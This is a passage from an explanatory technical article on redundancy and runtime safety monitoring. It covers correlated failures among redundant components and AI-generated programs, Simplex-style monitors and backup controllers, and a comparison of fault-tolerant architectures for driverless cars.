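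Some systems run two different programs and enter a safe state when they disagree, so they don't need a majority. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and a disagreement disconnected the system, because the crew could fly and land without it. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. This approach requires a safe state, and it misses cases in which both programs make the same mistake.

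Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that two programs fail independently. For example, showing that a pair fails together less than once in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years of operation.

### Shared errors among learned models

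AI has made extra versions of a program easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents from five vendors and projects, in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric error, using the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

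Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting did little to correct the shared geometric error, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, conducted a broader study of 12 language models, many of them small or now dated, on 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the share fell to 24%. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. Failures also coincided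 more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This is a bad sign for protective systems, since emergencies tend to involve unusual inputs.

Models that answer questions directly share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

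Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two results may be compatible, because one study measured whether wrong answers match and the other whether failures coincide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines these in one measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. This is close to what a designer needs to know, because matching wrong answers are the most likely to win a vote.

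Voting can even be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A simple vote gives weak models the same weight as strong ones, and the weak ones often agreed with each other.

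Results for perception are mixed. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors on images from a driving simulator. With five detectors, at least one was correct on 96% of objects on average, but all five were correct on only 63%. On a standard accuracy score, a majority vote of four detectors reached 0.609, the best single detector 0.588 and a majority vote of five 0.559. Requiring all five to agree gave 0.410 because it discarded too many real objects. Detectors with similar architectures shared more errors, so adding one similar to an existing detector improved results little.

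### How separate layers become coupled

β summarises how strongly channels are coupled without saying why. Hauge and colleagues group the causes under design, environment, and operation and maintenance. Norwegian rules require "sufficient independence" between offshore barriers, but barriers often use the same technology, stand in the same corrosive air and follow the same maintenance routine.

Maintenance is easy to overlook as a cause of shared failures because it is meant to keep the layers working. A technician with a faulty gauge can miscalibrate three transmitters in one afternoon, and two-out-of-three voting will then accept the wrong reading. Having different people calibrate the transmitters on different days reduces that risk.

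A shared power supply does little harm to de-energise-to-trip channels, but if two cooling pumps or two flight computers lose power together, the backup is lost just when it is needed. A power failure can also cut off help, as when it affects both driverless cars and the staff who assist them remotely.

Layers that are otherwise very different can fail together if they share sensors or networks. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about groups of AI models that vote on a decision. Models from different companies will still fail together if they all consult the same corrupted database, monitoring data or software tool, and adding another model that uses the same source does not help.

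Compromised credentials are harder to represent in the model. β describes accidental failures that occur at a steady rate, but an attacker chooses when to act and can disable the layers one by one before causing the emergency. If one administrator's password gives access to both the controller and its safety system, the effective β against an intruder with that password is close to 1. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers that were meant to shut down an industrial plant if its ordinary controls failed.

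One defence is a final layer that attackers cannot reach through the network. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes physical circuits next to a drone's actuators that limit thrust and movement whatever the software commands. The proposal is a concept without a prototype, but the principle is old. Mechanical relief valves already follow it, since an attacker with a stolen password cannot use it to open or close them.

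Another defence is to add a backup that does the same job by a different method. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019) calls this functional redundancy, as distinct from physical redundancy, which duplicates a system. On an uncrewed ship, contaminated fuel could stop two identical engines, but a battery-powered motor could still hold the ship away from rocks. The motor might therefore be a better backup than a second engine, even if it is slower and less efficient.

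### The complexity objection

Safety layers can also cause accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in hidden ways and that leave little time to intervene, and that safety devices add to those interactions. One of his cases is the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Its builders added a metal plate late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 the plate broke loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

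In his work on nuclear weapons and nuclear security, the political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument to people. Staff may take less care when they know somebody else is also checking, and managers may run a system harder because they believe it is well protected. Neither effect appears in a LOPA calculation, which treats each barrier's failure probability as fixed regardless of how many other barriers there are.

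The two-channel example shows roughly how large these effects would have to be to cancel the benefit of a second channel. Suppose that staff relax once the second channel is installed and test both every two years instead of every year. With β at 5%, the pair then fails on about 0.0012 of demands. The improvement over one channel tested yearly falls from 16-fold to sevenfold, so complacency removes more than half of the benefit. To lose all of it, staff would have to test only about once every seven and a half years. Managers could also cancel the benefit by running the plant so hard that emergencies became 16 times as frequent.

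This arithmetic accounts for carelessness but not for new kinds of accident, such as the one at Fermi. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can lower reliability by adding parts that can fail. A majority vote among three independent channels helps only if each is right more than half the time. The device that counts the votes is a single point of failure unless designers duplicate it too.

Supporters of defence in depth reply that analysts never know every way a barrier can fail, so a design with one barrier depends on the analysts having missed nothing important. Extra layers help protect against failures the analysis missed. They can be worth having without being perfectly independent, but designers must look for what the layers share.

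Perrow's objection applies less strongly to a relief valve, which works without power, data or an operator, than to another computer on the plant's network. The valve can stick or leak, but it has few ways to interfere with the other barriers. The computer needs software updates, passwords and data on the plant's condition that other layers also use, and any of these can spread one fault to several layers.

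## Monitors that switch to a backup controller

Runtime assurance systems calculate, many times a second, whether a moving machine still has room to stop. A relief valve opens at one fixed pressure, but the distance at which a car must brake for a wall depends on its speed. At walking pace one metre is plenty, while at motorway speed the car may need more than 70 metres. Runtime assurance also lets engineers use a main controller that nobody has been able to verify, such as a neural network.

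### The main controller, the monitor and the backup

Hobbs and colleagues divide a runtime assurance system into a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. At each step the main controller proposes a command, such as an acceleration. The monitor uses the machine's state (its position, speed and whatever else determines how it will move) to check whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety after that command. If not, the backup's command replaces the main controller's.

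The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic version, in which engineers certify both the backup controller and the switching logic in advance. The logic switches to the backup when the machine could otherwise leave its safe region before the next check. The main controller does not need certification because the proof does not rely on it.

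This makes Simplex attractive for learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts it as the protective layer during operation, on the grounds that complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is not yet feasible. Self-driving cars use related designs, in which one part drives, another checks and a third takes over.

Hobbs and colleagues advise leaving out the runtime assurance monitor if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. A monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and software that an attacker could target. It also needs verification, so supporters of Simplex favour simple switching logic and backup actions planned in advance.

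### The safe set and the braking example

The mathematics starts with two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. For a car facing a wall, that means any position short of the wall, at any speed. The smaller safe set contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the system within the constraint set forever.

The boundary of the safe set follows from the stopping distance, which is v²/(2a) for a car with speed v and braking deceleration a. A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 225/12 = 18.75 m to stop. If 0.1 seconds pass between the measurement and the start of braking, the car covers another 1.5 m. So the monitor must act by the time the car is 20.25 m from the wall.

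Hobbs and colleagues describe the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. They work it out for a double integrator, which is the engineering term for an object whose acceleration is under direct control, such as a car or spacecraft moving in a straight line. The wall is at position zero, x₁ is the car's position (negative before the wall) and x₂ is its speed towards the wall. In units where the hardest possible braking is 1, a car approaching the wall has:

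h = −2x₁ − x₂²

The distance to the wall, d, is −x₁. For a braking limit of a, the same function becomes:

h = 2ad − v²

For the car in the example, h = 12d − v². At 15 m/s, h is 0 when the car is 18.75 m from the wall and 18 when it is 20.25 m away. A car that is stationary or moving away is safe anywhere short of the wall.

The word "for ever" in the definition is what engineers call forward invariance. A set is forward invariant under a controller if a machine that starts inside the set and follows that controller never leaves it. This is easy to check for the car. Under full braking the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate a, so:

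dh/dt = 2a × (−v) − 2v × (−a) = 0

Full braking thus keeps h constant until the car stops, when the distance left is h/(2a). If braking takes effect while h is 18, the car stops 1.5 m short of the wall. If h is already negative, the car hits the wall even under full braking, unless it can steer away.

The safe set depends on the backup as well as the machine. A backup that brakes at only 3 m/s² needs 37.5 m to stop from the same speed, not counting any delay. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest safe set that any permitted controller could achieve. Designers try to make their safe set nearly that large, because the backup takes over needlessly in every recoverable state they leave out.

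The backup should take over while h is still slightly positive, so the switching rule is h ≤ ε, where ε is a small buffer. In the paper's mass-on-a-spring example, the printed rule instead turns the backup on when h ≥ ε. The inequality appears to be reversed, since the accompanying text has the backup acting near the boundary, where h is small. Taken literally, the printed rule would put the backup in charge almost everywhere and return control to the main controller when the system is close to becoming unsafe.

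ε must increase with speed. If the car holds its speed during a delay of t seconds, h falls by 2avt. At 15 m/s that is 2 × 6 × 15 × 0.1 = 18, which matches the figure above. At 30 m/s it is 36, so a fixed buffer of 18 would be too small.

The 20.25 m also assumes that the main controller does nothing worse than hold the car's speed during the delay. If a faulty controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for that tenth of a second, the monitor has to act by about 21 m. If the monitor checks only ten times a second, the car may also be just outside the line at one check and 1.5 m past it at the next. The algorithms in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial deal with this by testing the state that the proposed command would lead to at the next step.

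### Switching to a backup or correcting the command

A basic Simplex system offers only two commands. The car either does what the main controller wants or brakes as hard as it can, which is unpleasant for passengers. A safety filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. Most such filters use a control barrier function, which is a function like h together with a limit on how fast it may fall:

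dh/dt ≥ −kh

Here k is a positive constant chosen by the designer. Far from the wall, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

For the car, let u be the acceleration, with negative values for braking. Then dh/dt = −2v(a + u), and the condition becomes:

u ≤ −a + kh/(2v)

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the main controller proposed. For a machine with many motors, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

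Suppose the main controller is set to hold 15 m/s, and ignore the delay. With k at 1 per second, the filter starts braking gently 33.75 m from the wall. With the same k, if the sensors first detected the wall at 25 m, h would be 75 and the filter would brake at 3.5 m/s², a little over half the maximum. With k at 10, the filter would not intervene until 20.25 m, but the braking would then build up much faster. Designers therefore have to choose between intervening early and gently or late and abruptly.

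Hobbs and colleagues compared filters with Simplex switches in a simulation where the main controller keeps accelerating towards an obstacle. The filters were slightly more conservative, but their commands changed smoothly. A switch can flip rapidly between the main controller and the backup, an effect called chatter, which wears out actuators. According to Hobbs and colleagues, filters avoid chatter but need more computing.

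*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), by contrast, lists chatter as a drawback of filters. The disagreement may come from implementation, since a filter that recalculates only at intervals can repeatedly overshoot and correct itself. The paper identifies the weakness of Simplex as the limited size of the region that engineers can certify for the backup. Its design provides several backups and builds a safe region from them during operation, so that one backup can recover the machine from a state that another cannot handle. The design kept a path-following robot safe when the researchers injected faults.

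A filter can also be left with no permitted command. If something pushes the car outside the safe set, h is negative and the formula requires harder braking than the car can deliver. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for that case.

Filters are useful where the main controller changes constantly. The Robotarium, for example, is a laboratory where outside researchers can program small robots over the internet. Checking every program would be impractical, so the operators treat the programs as black boxes and run a filter that keeps the robots from colliding.

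### Calculating the safe set in advance or simulating the backup

The function h for the car fits on one line and takes almost no time to evaluate. An aircraft has many more variables, and engineers often cannot find such a formula for it, or they find one that covers only a small part of the true safe set.

The alternative is to simulate the backup controller during operation. For the car, the monitor predicts the state one step after the proposed command and simulates full braking from there. It accepts the command only if the simulated car stops before the wall. More generally, the simulated run must stay within the constraint set and end in a backup set, a small region where the machine can safely remain. To remain in such a region, a car can stay stopped, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can follow an orbit that keeps clear of its neighbours. The F-16's ground-collision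 avoidance system uses this kind of look-ahead.

Simulation adapts more easily to changing conditions than a safe set calculated in advance. If the road becomes wet, the monitor needs a new braking limit, whereas the safe set may need recalculating from scratch. But prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated run, and a simulation checks only a finite number of moments, so it can miss a brief violation between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues describe combining the methods. If engineers calculate a larger backup set beforehand, the monitor can use a shorter simulation to reach it.

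### Latching, and tests on a pendulum and a rover

An unlatched system returns control to the main controller as soon as the warning condition clears. If the main controller is still issuing the same unsafe commands, the machine heads back to the boundary and the backup takes over again. A latched system keeps the backup in control until the machine meets a separate release condition, such as reaching a particular state or getting a person's approval. Latching reduces repeated switching between controllers, called chatter, but makes false activations more disruptive. A false sensor reading that might slow an unlatched car for a fraction of a second could leave a latched car stopped in the road.

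Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested both kinds of release condition on physical machines. They ran a neural network and the safety software on one chip, in separate virtual machines that a hypervisor kept isolated from each other.

The simpler machine was an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. The network balanced the pole, with a conventional controller as the backup. The monitor calculated an instability index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup was expected to recover. It switched to the backup at 1 and returned control to the network only once the index fell below 0.1. In one test, a push sent the pole towards a fall while the network was controlling it. The backup rebalanced the pole, and the network then resumed control.

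The guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state before allowing a command, because a bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues skipped this prediction to save computing time, reasoning that their estimate of the recoverable region was much smaller than the real one. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and sampled the edge of the estimated region. They found no state that the backup could not handle, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. The pendulum results are therefore good evidence that the system works in practice, but they do not demonstrate the full theoretical guarantee.

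The timing margin was also small, with the longest of 10,000 measured exchanges between the safety software and the network taking 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period. A late response is not necessarily dangerous, because the monitor also checks whether the network's commands are fresh and can switch to the backup controller if they are not.

The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a corridor using a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The monitor capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and at 1 m/s when it was closer. If the rover got closer still, the monitor stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds, the time between lidar scans. The rover would travel 30 cm in that time at its top speed of about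 3 m/s.

Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor reduced the speed near walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

However, the attack exposed a weakness in the design of the zones. The researchers had made them smaller at the sides than in front, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by noting that the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The protection therefore depended on a speed limit in the untrusted controller, which the simulated attack removed. The reported run ended without a collision, but one run is little evidence of how much margin was left.

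### Backups that nobody has verified

Classic Simplex is hard to apply to complicated machines because somebody has to prove that the backup works. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking the backup's plans during operation. Each step goes as follows:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
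2. The backup builds a plan that begins with that command and then brings the machine to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe for ever, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or arrives late, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the plan already in storage.

The proof is by induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always available. This holds even if both controllers produce nonsense. The proof assumes a safe initial plan, an accurate model of the machine and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe plan.

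Mehmood and colleagues tested the design by simulating twelve robots that each crossed a circle to the opposite side. They deliberately weakened both controllers so that the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The module fell back on a stored plan 10 times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed was 1.7.

A harder test used models of F-16 aircraft that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 m) apart.

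| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much straighter because it intervened only when the limit was at risk. But this left a margin of only half a foot with 15 aircraft, so a position error of that size in a real aircraft could have broken the limit. The limit itself therefore has to include any allowance for error.

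Computing time would also be a problem. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. If one processor had to simulate 15 aircraft, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, while the aircraft took almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. If the calculations ran late, the flight would remain safe because the aircraft would follow their stored plans, but the main controller would lose control until the calculations caught up. Faster or parallel computers would help.

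### Monitors for perception

The monitors described so far depend on correct obstacle positions. In a driverless car, a neural network may be more likely to miss an obstacle altogether. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, guards against this with a separate obstacle detector that applies simple geometry to lidar data. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance, and can use this to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

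The detector does not detect lanes, so the car may brake for an object that is not in its way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the safety layer use the neural network's lane detection, which runtime assurance designs normally rule out. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

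The tests used a driving simulator, with the obstacle hidden from the driving network and 10 runs for each combination of obstacle position and safety setup. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it every time without a safety layer and stopped every time with either Perception Simplex or the new design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never hit it in any setup, but it completed its route in only one of 10 runs with Perception Simplex and in seven of 10 with the new design.

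In another simulator, the safety layer could also report the missed obstacle to the route planner and request a new path. Of 39 routes that had an obstacle in the car's lane, the car then completed the 29 on which the planner changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop.

Bansal and colleagues prove that using lane detection does not weaken the protection against a fault in obstacle detection alone, provided neither function uses the other's output. According to their formulas, however, it does raise the risk when both functions fail. Suppose that a lane-detection fault has a 0.2 probability of causing an accident by itself, that an uncorrected obstacle-detection fault has a 0.9 probability of doing so, and that a lane-detection fault misleads the safety layer half the time. With both faults present, the probability of an accident is 0.2 with Perception Simplex, 0.56 with the new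 design and 0.92 with no safety layer. These inputs are illustrative, but the order is the same for any values.

Bansal and colleagues exclude this double fault from the guarantees of both designs. But it may not be rare, because one driving network in their test car produced both the lane and the obstacle detections from the same cameras and lidar. Glare or an unfamiliar road could therefore corrupt both at once. The same common-cause problem limits duplicated valves. The researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct, so their experiments could not measure the added risk.

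### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees depend on conditions that can fail in operation. The table uses the earlier example of the car travelling at 15 m/s, whose monitor acts at a measured distance of 20.25 m and normally stops it just short of the wall. Each row changes one condition.

| Assumption | What goes wrong | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | A wet road reduces braking from 6 to 4 m/s² | 8.7 m/s (31 km/h) |
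| The sensor data are true | The measured distance is 2 m too long | 4.9 m/s (18 km/h) |
| The switch is timely | Braking starts after 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1 | 6.0 m/s (22 km/h) |
| The backup works from the present state | An obstacle appears 15 m ahead | 7.9 m/s (29 km/h) |

Engineers can allow for model errors by planning for the worst conditions they consider plausible. The monitor then checks that the backup would succeed under every disturbance within a stated bound. If the monitor always uses the wet-road braking figure of 4 m/s², it intervenes at 29.6 m and protects the car on wet and dry roads, but on a dry road this is more than nine metres earlier than necessary. The guarantee does not cover conditions outside the bound, such as ice.

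Bad sensor data can make a monitor dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit on an F-16, which could lead a badly designed system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. They recommend checking for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. These checks cannot catch a wrong value that looks plausible, so the monitor may also need a second, different sensor.

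Small sensor errors of known size are easier to handle. In Mehmood and colleagues' simulation of seven robots, it took about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate every position the robots might reach given a limit on sensor error. But there is little evidence on larger sensor faults. Nesti and colleagues did not test any, and Bansal and colleagues assumed none would occur.

To switch in time, the monitor must keep running even if the main controller crashes or uses up the computer's capacity. Running the two in separate virtual machines helps, but virtual machines on the same chip still share its power supply and any hardware fault. If the backup is a person, switching takes far longer than a tenth of a second.

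No monitor can prevent a collision if the obstacle first appears inside the stopping distance. Braking still reduces the impact speed, to about half the original speed for the car in the table. A car can also limit its speed so that it can stop within the distance its sensors can see, as Perception Simplex does for stationary obstacles. This limit does not guarantee that the car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

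A backup controller sometimes works only if another part of the system also switches to its backup. Phan and colleagues describe a rover that must never run out of power. When its battery is low, the backup mission planner sends it back to the last charging station. This relies on the return trip using no more energy than the outward one, which only the backup navigation controller guarantees. The main navigation controller may take a longer route and drain the battery, so both backups have to take over together.

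A monitor also enforces only the rules engineers have written into it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulated a car whose faulty route planner skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted time. The car completed 44% of its missions both with no monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards such as collisions. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the figure to 73%.

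Adding rules shrinks the safe set, so the backup takes over more often. The rules can also conflict. For example, an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and about to enter a no-fly zone at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it may pull the aircraft up into the no-fly zone. An integrated monitor could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

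## Redundant designs for self-driving cars compared

A monitor with one backup controller protects a car only while both work. A driverless car on a motorway has nobody on board to take over, and stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. Engineers therefore give such cars several computers and must decide what the car does when one fails. It can stop at once, while the rest of its protection is intact, or keep driving with less protection.

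Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compared four designs in one probabilistic model of a "highway pilot", a system that drives on motorways without human supervision. The designs come from a working group of The Autonomous, an industry network started by TTTech Auto, a company that employs two of the study's five authors. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), the group had already judged designs by qualitative criteria and favoured those that combine a doer, a checker and a fallback. These three parts correspond to the main controller, monitor and backup controller in runtime assurance.

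### What each design does at the first and second failure

Each design has three or four complex parts, such as a computer that perceives the road and plans a path. It also has two copies of a simple part that selects which commands reach the steering and brakes. A complex part can fail silently, producing no output, or erratically, producing wrong output. Simple parts only fail silently, and the car can lose one copy without any effect.

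- **Triple modular redundancy** has three channels that each do the whole driving task with different software. Voters pass on an output that at least two channels roughly agree on. If only one channel still produces output, the voters accept it.
- **Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback** has a main driving system, a fallback system and one monitor that checks both.
- **Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback** has a main layer and a backup layer, each with its own driving system and its own checker.
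- **AD-EYE** has a main channel, a supervisor that sets limits on what the main channel may do, and a backup whose plans nothing checks.

In the model, a stop is safe if a working computer plans it. If no usable plan is available, the car makes a last-resort stop by following a braking plan stored in advance, and this stop sometimes fails.

| Design | First failure of a complex part | Second failure |
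|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | The car keeps driving on the other two channels. | If both failed channels are silent, the car drives on the third. If either is erratic, the voters usually find no majority and the car makes a last-resort stop. Two channels with the same wrong output win the vote, which is unsafe. |
| Channel-wise | The car stops, normally under the control of whichever driving system still works. A silent monitor leads to a last-resort stop. | This matters mainly if it happens during the stop. The outcome is unsafe if a faulty monitor accepts an unsafe plan. |
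| Layer-wise | If the main layer fails, the backup layer stops the car. If the backup layer fails, the car keeps driving. | With the backup layer gone, a detected failure in the main layer leaves only the last-resort stop. |
| AD-EYE | The car usually stops. It keeps driving if the backup becomes erratic, because nothing detects this. | If the main channel then fails, the car follows the backup's unsafe plan. |

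### The inputs, and a single-channel baseline

Drago and colleagues gave every complex part a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours, and every simple part a rate of 10⁻⁶. In their main comparison, 87.5% of failures in complex parts are independent and the rest are common-cause failures. Thirty percent of failures are erratic, and the last-resort stop succeeds 85% of the time.

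Triple redundancy needs one more input, the rate at which healthy channels disagree, because its channels run different software. Two healthy channels may choose different but equally safe plans, for example if one brakes behind a lorry while the other overtakes it. The voters may then find no majority. The study tried rates of 10⁻⁴ (high), 10⁻⁵ (medium) and 10⁻⁶ (low) per hour.

The study did not include a car with a single channel, but its inputs are enough for a rough separate calculation. Suppose that every erratic failure is unsafe and every silent failure triggers the same last-resort stop. The share of failures that end unsafely is then:

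0.3 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.405

By 5,000 hours, 4.9% of such cars (1 − e^(−0.05)) would have failed. About 2% of all cars would therefore have ended unsafely by then, and 12% by 35,000 hours. This baseline assumes that the device that triggers the last-resort stop never fails.

### Four measures, four rankings

The model includes no repairs, so every car eventually stops for good or ends unsafely. Drago and colleagues followed the designs to 35,000 hours and also calculated how they would end if run indefinitely.

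| Measure | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Safety over time (no unsafe ending so far) | Layer-wise; channel-wise and low-disagreement triple redundancy; AD-EYE; medium-disagreement triple redundancy; high-disagreement triple redundancy |
| Continued operation (still driving) | Low- and medium-disagreement triple redundancy; layer-wise; AD-EYE; channel-wise; high-disagreement triple redundancy |
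| Mean time to failure (average time until the car stops for good or ends unsafely) | Low- and medium-disagreement triple redundancy; layer-wise; AD-EYE and channel-wise; high-disagreement triple redundancy |
| Final outcome (ends in a safe stop) | AD-EYE; channel-wise; high-disagreement triple redundancy; medium- and low-disagreement triple redundancy and layer-wise |

The channel-wise design becomes safer than low-disagreement triple redundancy as hours accumulate. The layer-wise design is the safest over 35,000 hours but has one of the worst final outcomes.

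Simple arithmetic with the study's inputs gives the same ranking by mean time to failure, though these estimates are not from the study and leave out common-cause failures. A channel-wise car stops when any of its three complex parts fails, so it runs for an average of about 1/(3 × 10⁻⁵), or 33,000 hours. A layer-wise car stops when either part of its main layer fails, after about 50,000 hours. A car with triple redundancy runs for about 124,000 hours with low disagreement, 75,000 with medium and 12,000 with high.

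A single-channel car would run for 100,000 hours before stopping, longer than all of these designs except low-disagreement triple redundancy, because it has fewer parts that can fail. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day would have one car stop about every three days if the cars were channel-wise, and about every eight days if they were single-channel.

However, the extra stops reduce the danger. In a channel-wise car, a single failure leads most directly to an unsafe outcome when the monitor stays silent and the last-resort stop then fails. This happens at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour (10⁻⁵ × 0.7 × 0.15), compared with about 4 × 10⁻⁶ unsafe outcomes per hour for the single-channel car. Common-cause failures and monitor errors would narrow this gap somewhat.

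### Why designs that keep driving end unsafely more often

A car that keeps driving after a failure is less protected against the next one. Once two channels of a triple-redundant car have gone silent, the third controls the car unchecked, and its failure has the same 40% chance of ending unsafely as a failure in the single-channel baseline. Erratic channels can also accumulate until two of them produce matching wrong outputs.

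The layer-wise design has a similar weakness. If the main layer fails first, the backup layer can make a controlled stop. If the backup layer has already failed when the main layer fails, the car depends on a last-resort stop that fails 15% of the time. Double failures are rare early on, which is why this design leads on safety over time, but they become more common the longer the car goes without repair.

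The channel-wise design avoids most of this risk because it stops while it still has a working driving system. AD-EYE usually does the same, and its final outcomes are slightly better. Drago and colleagues suggest that frequent emergency stops may give the channel-wise design more chances to end unsafely.

For a maintained fleet, safety during the first few thousand hours is a better guide to choosing a design than the final outcome, because no operator would run a car until its last computer failed.

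### Why disagreement makes triple redundancy worst

With high disagreement, the voters lose their majority about once every 10,000 hours even if nothing has broken, and each time the car makes a last-resort stop. By 5,000 hours, about 39% of cars would have made one, and 15% of those stops would have failed. About 5.9% of all cars would therefore have had an unsafe ending, roughly three times the 2% for single-channel cars. The redundant car would remain less safe than the single-channel car throughout the 35,000 hours.

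The same design does better on final outcome because nearly all its cars end with a last-resort stop, and 85% of those stops succeed. Few of its cars keep running long enough to drive on a single channel.

This result depends on the rule for disagreements as much as on the channels. If healthy channels disagree briefly, the voters could keep the previous plan or prefer one channel, and the car would not need to stop. The model includes neither option. It does show a drawback of using different software, which makes the channels less likely to share a mistake but also makes healthy channels harder to compare.

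### Which results depend on the inputs

Drago and colleagues varied the main inputs one at a time. When the share of erratic failures rose from 10% to 50%, the layer-wise design and triple redundancy ended unsafely more often, while the results for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design changed little. The single-channel baseline's share of unsafe endings would rise from 24% to 58%.

More erratic failures also lengthened AD-EYE's mean time to failure, partly because an erratic backup goes undetected and the car keeps driving without a usable one. A long mean time to failure can therefore hide a loss of protection.

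The study varied the success rate of the last-resort stop from 75% to 95%. This rate mattered most for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design because they use the stop most. It had no effect on mean time to failure, since the trip ends whether or not the stop succeeds.

Changing the share of independent failures barely affected final outcomes and did not change how the designs ranked by mean time to failure. This is surprising, because shared failures dominated in the duplicated valves described earlier. The results probably differ because technicians test and repair the valves every year, which clears most independent failures before a second one occurs. In the car model, independent failures accumulate. By 35,000 hours, two complex parts have about a 7% chance of having both failed independently and at most a 4% chance of having failed together.

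### Repair, and a time limit on degraded driving

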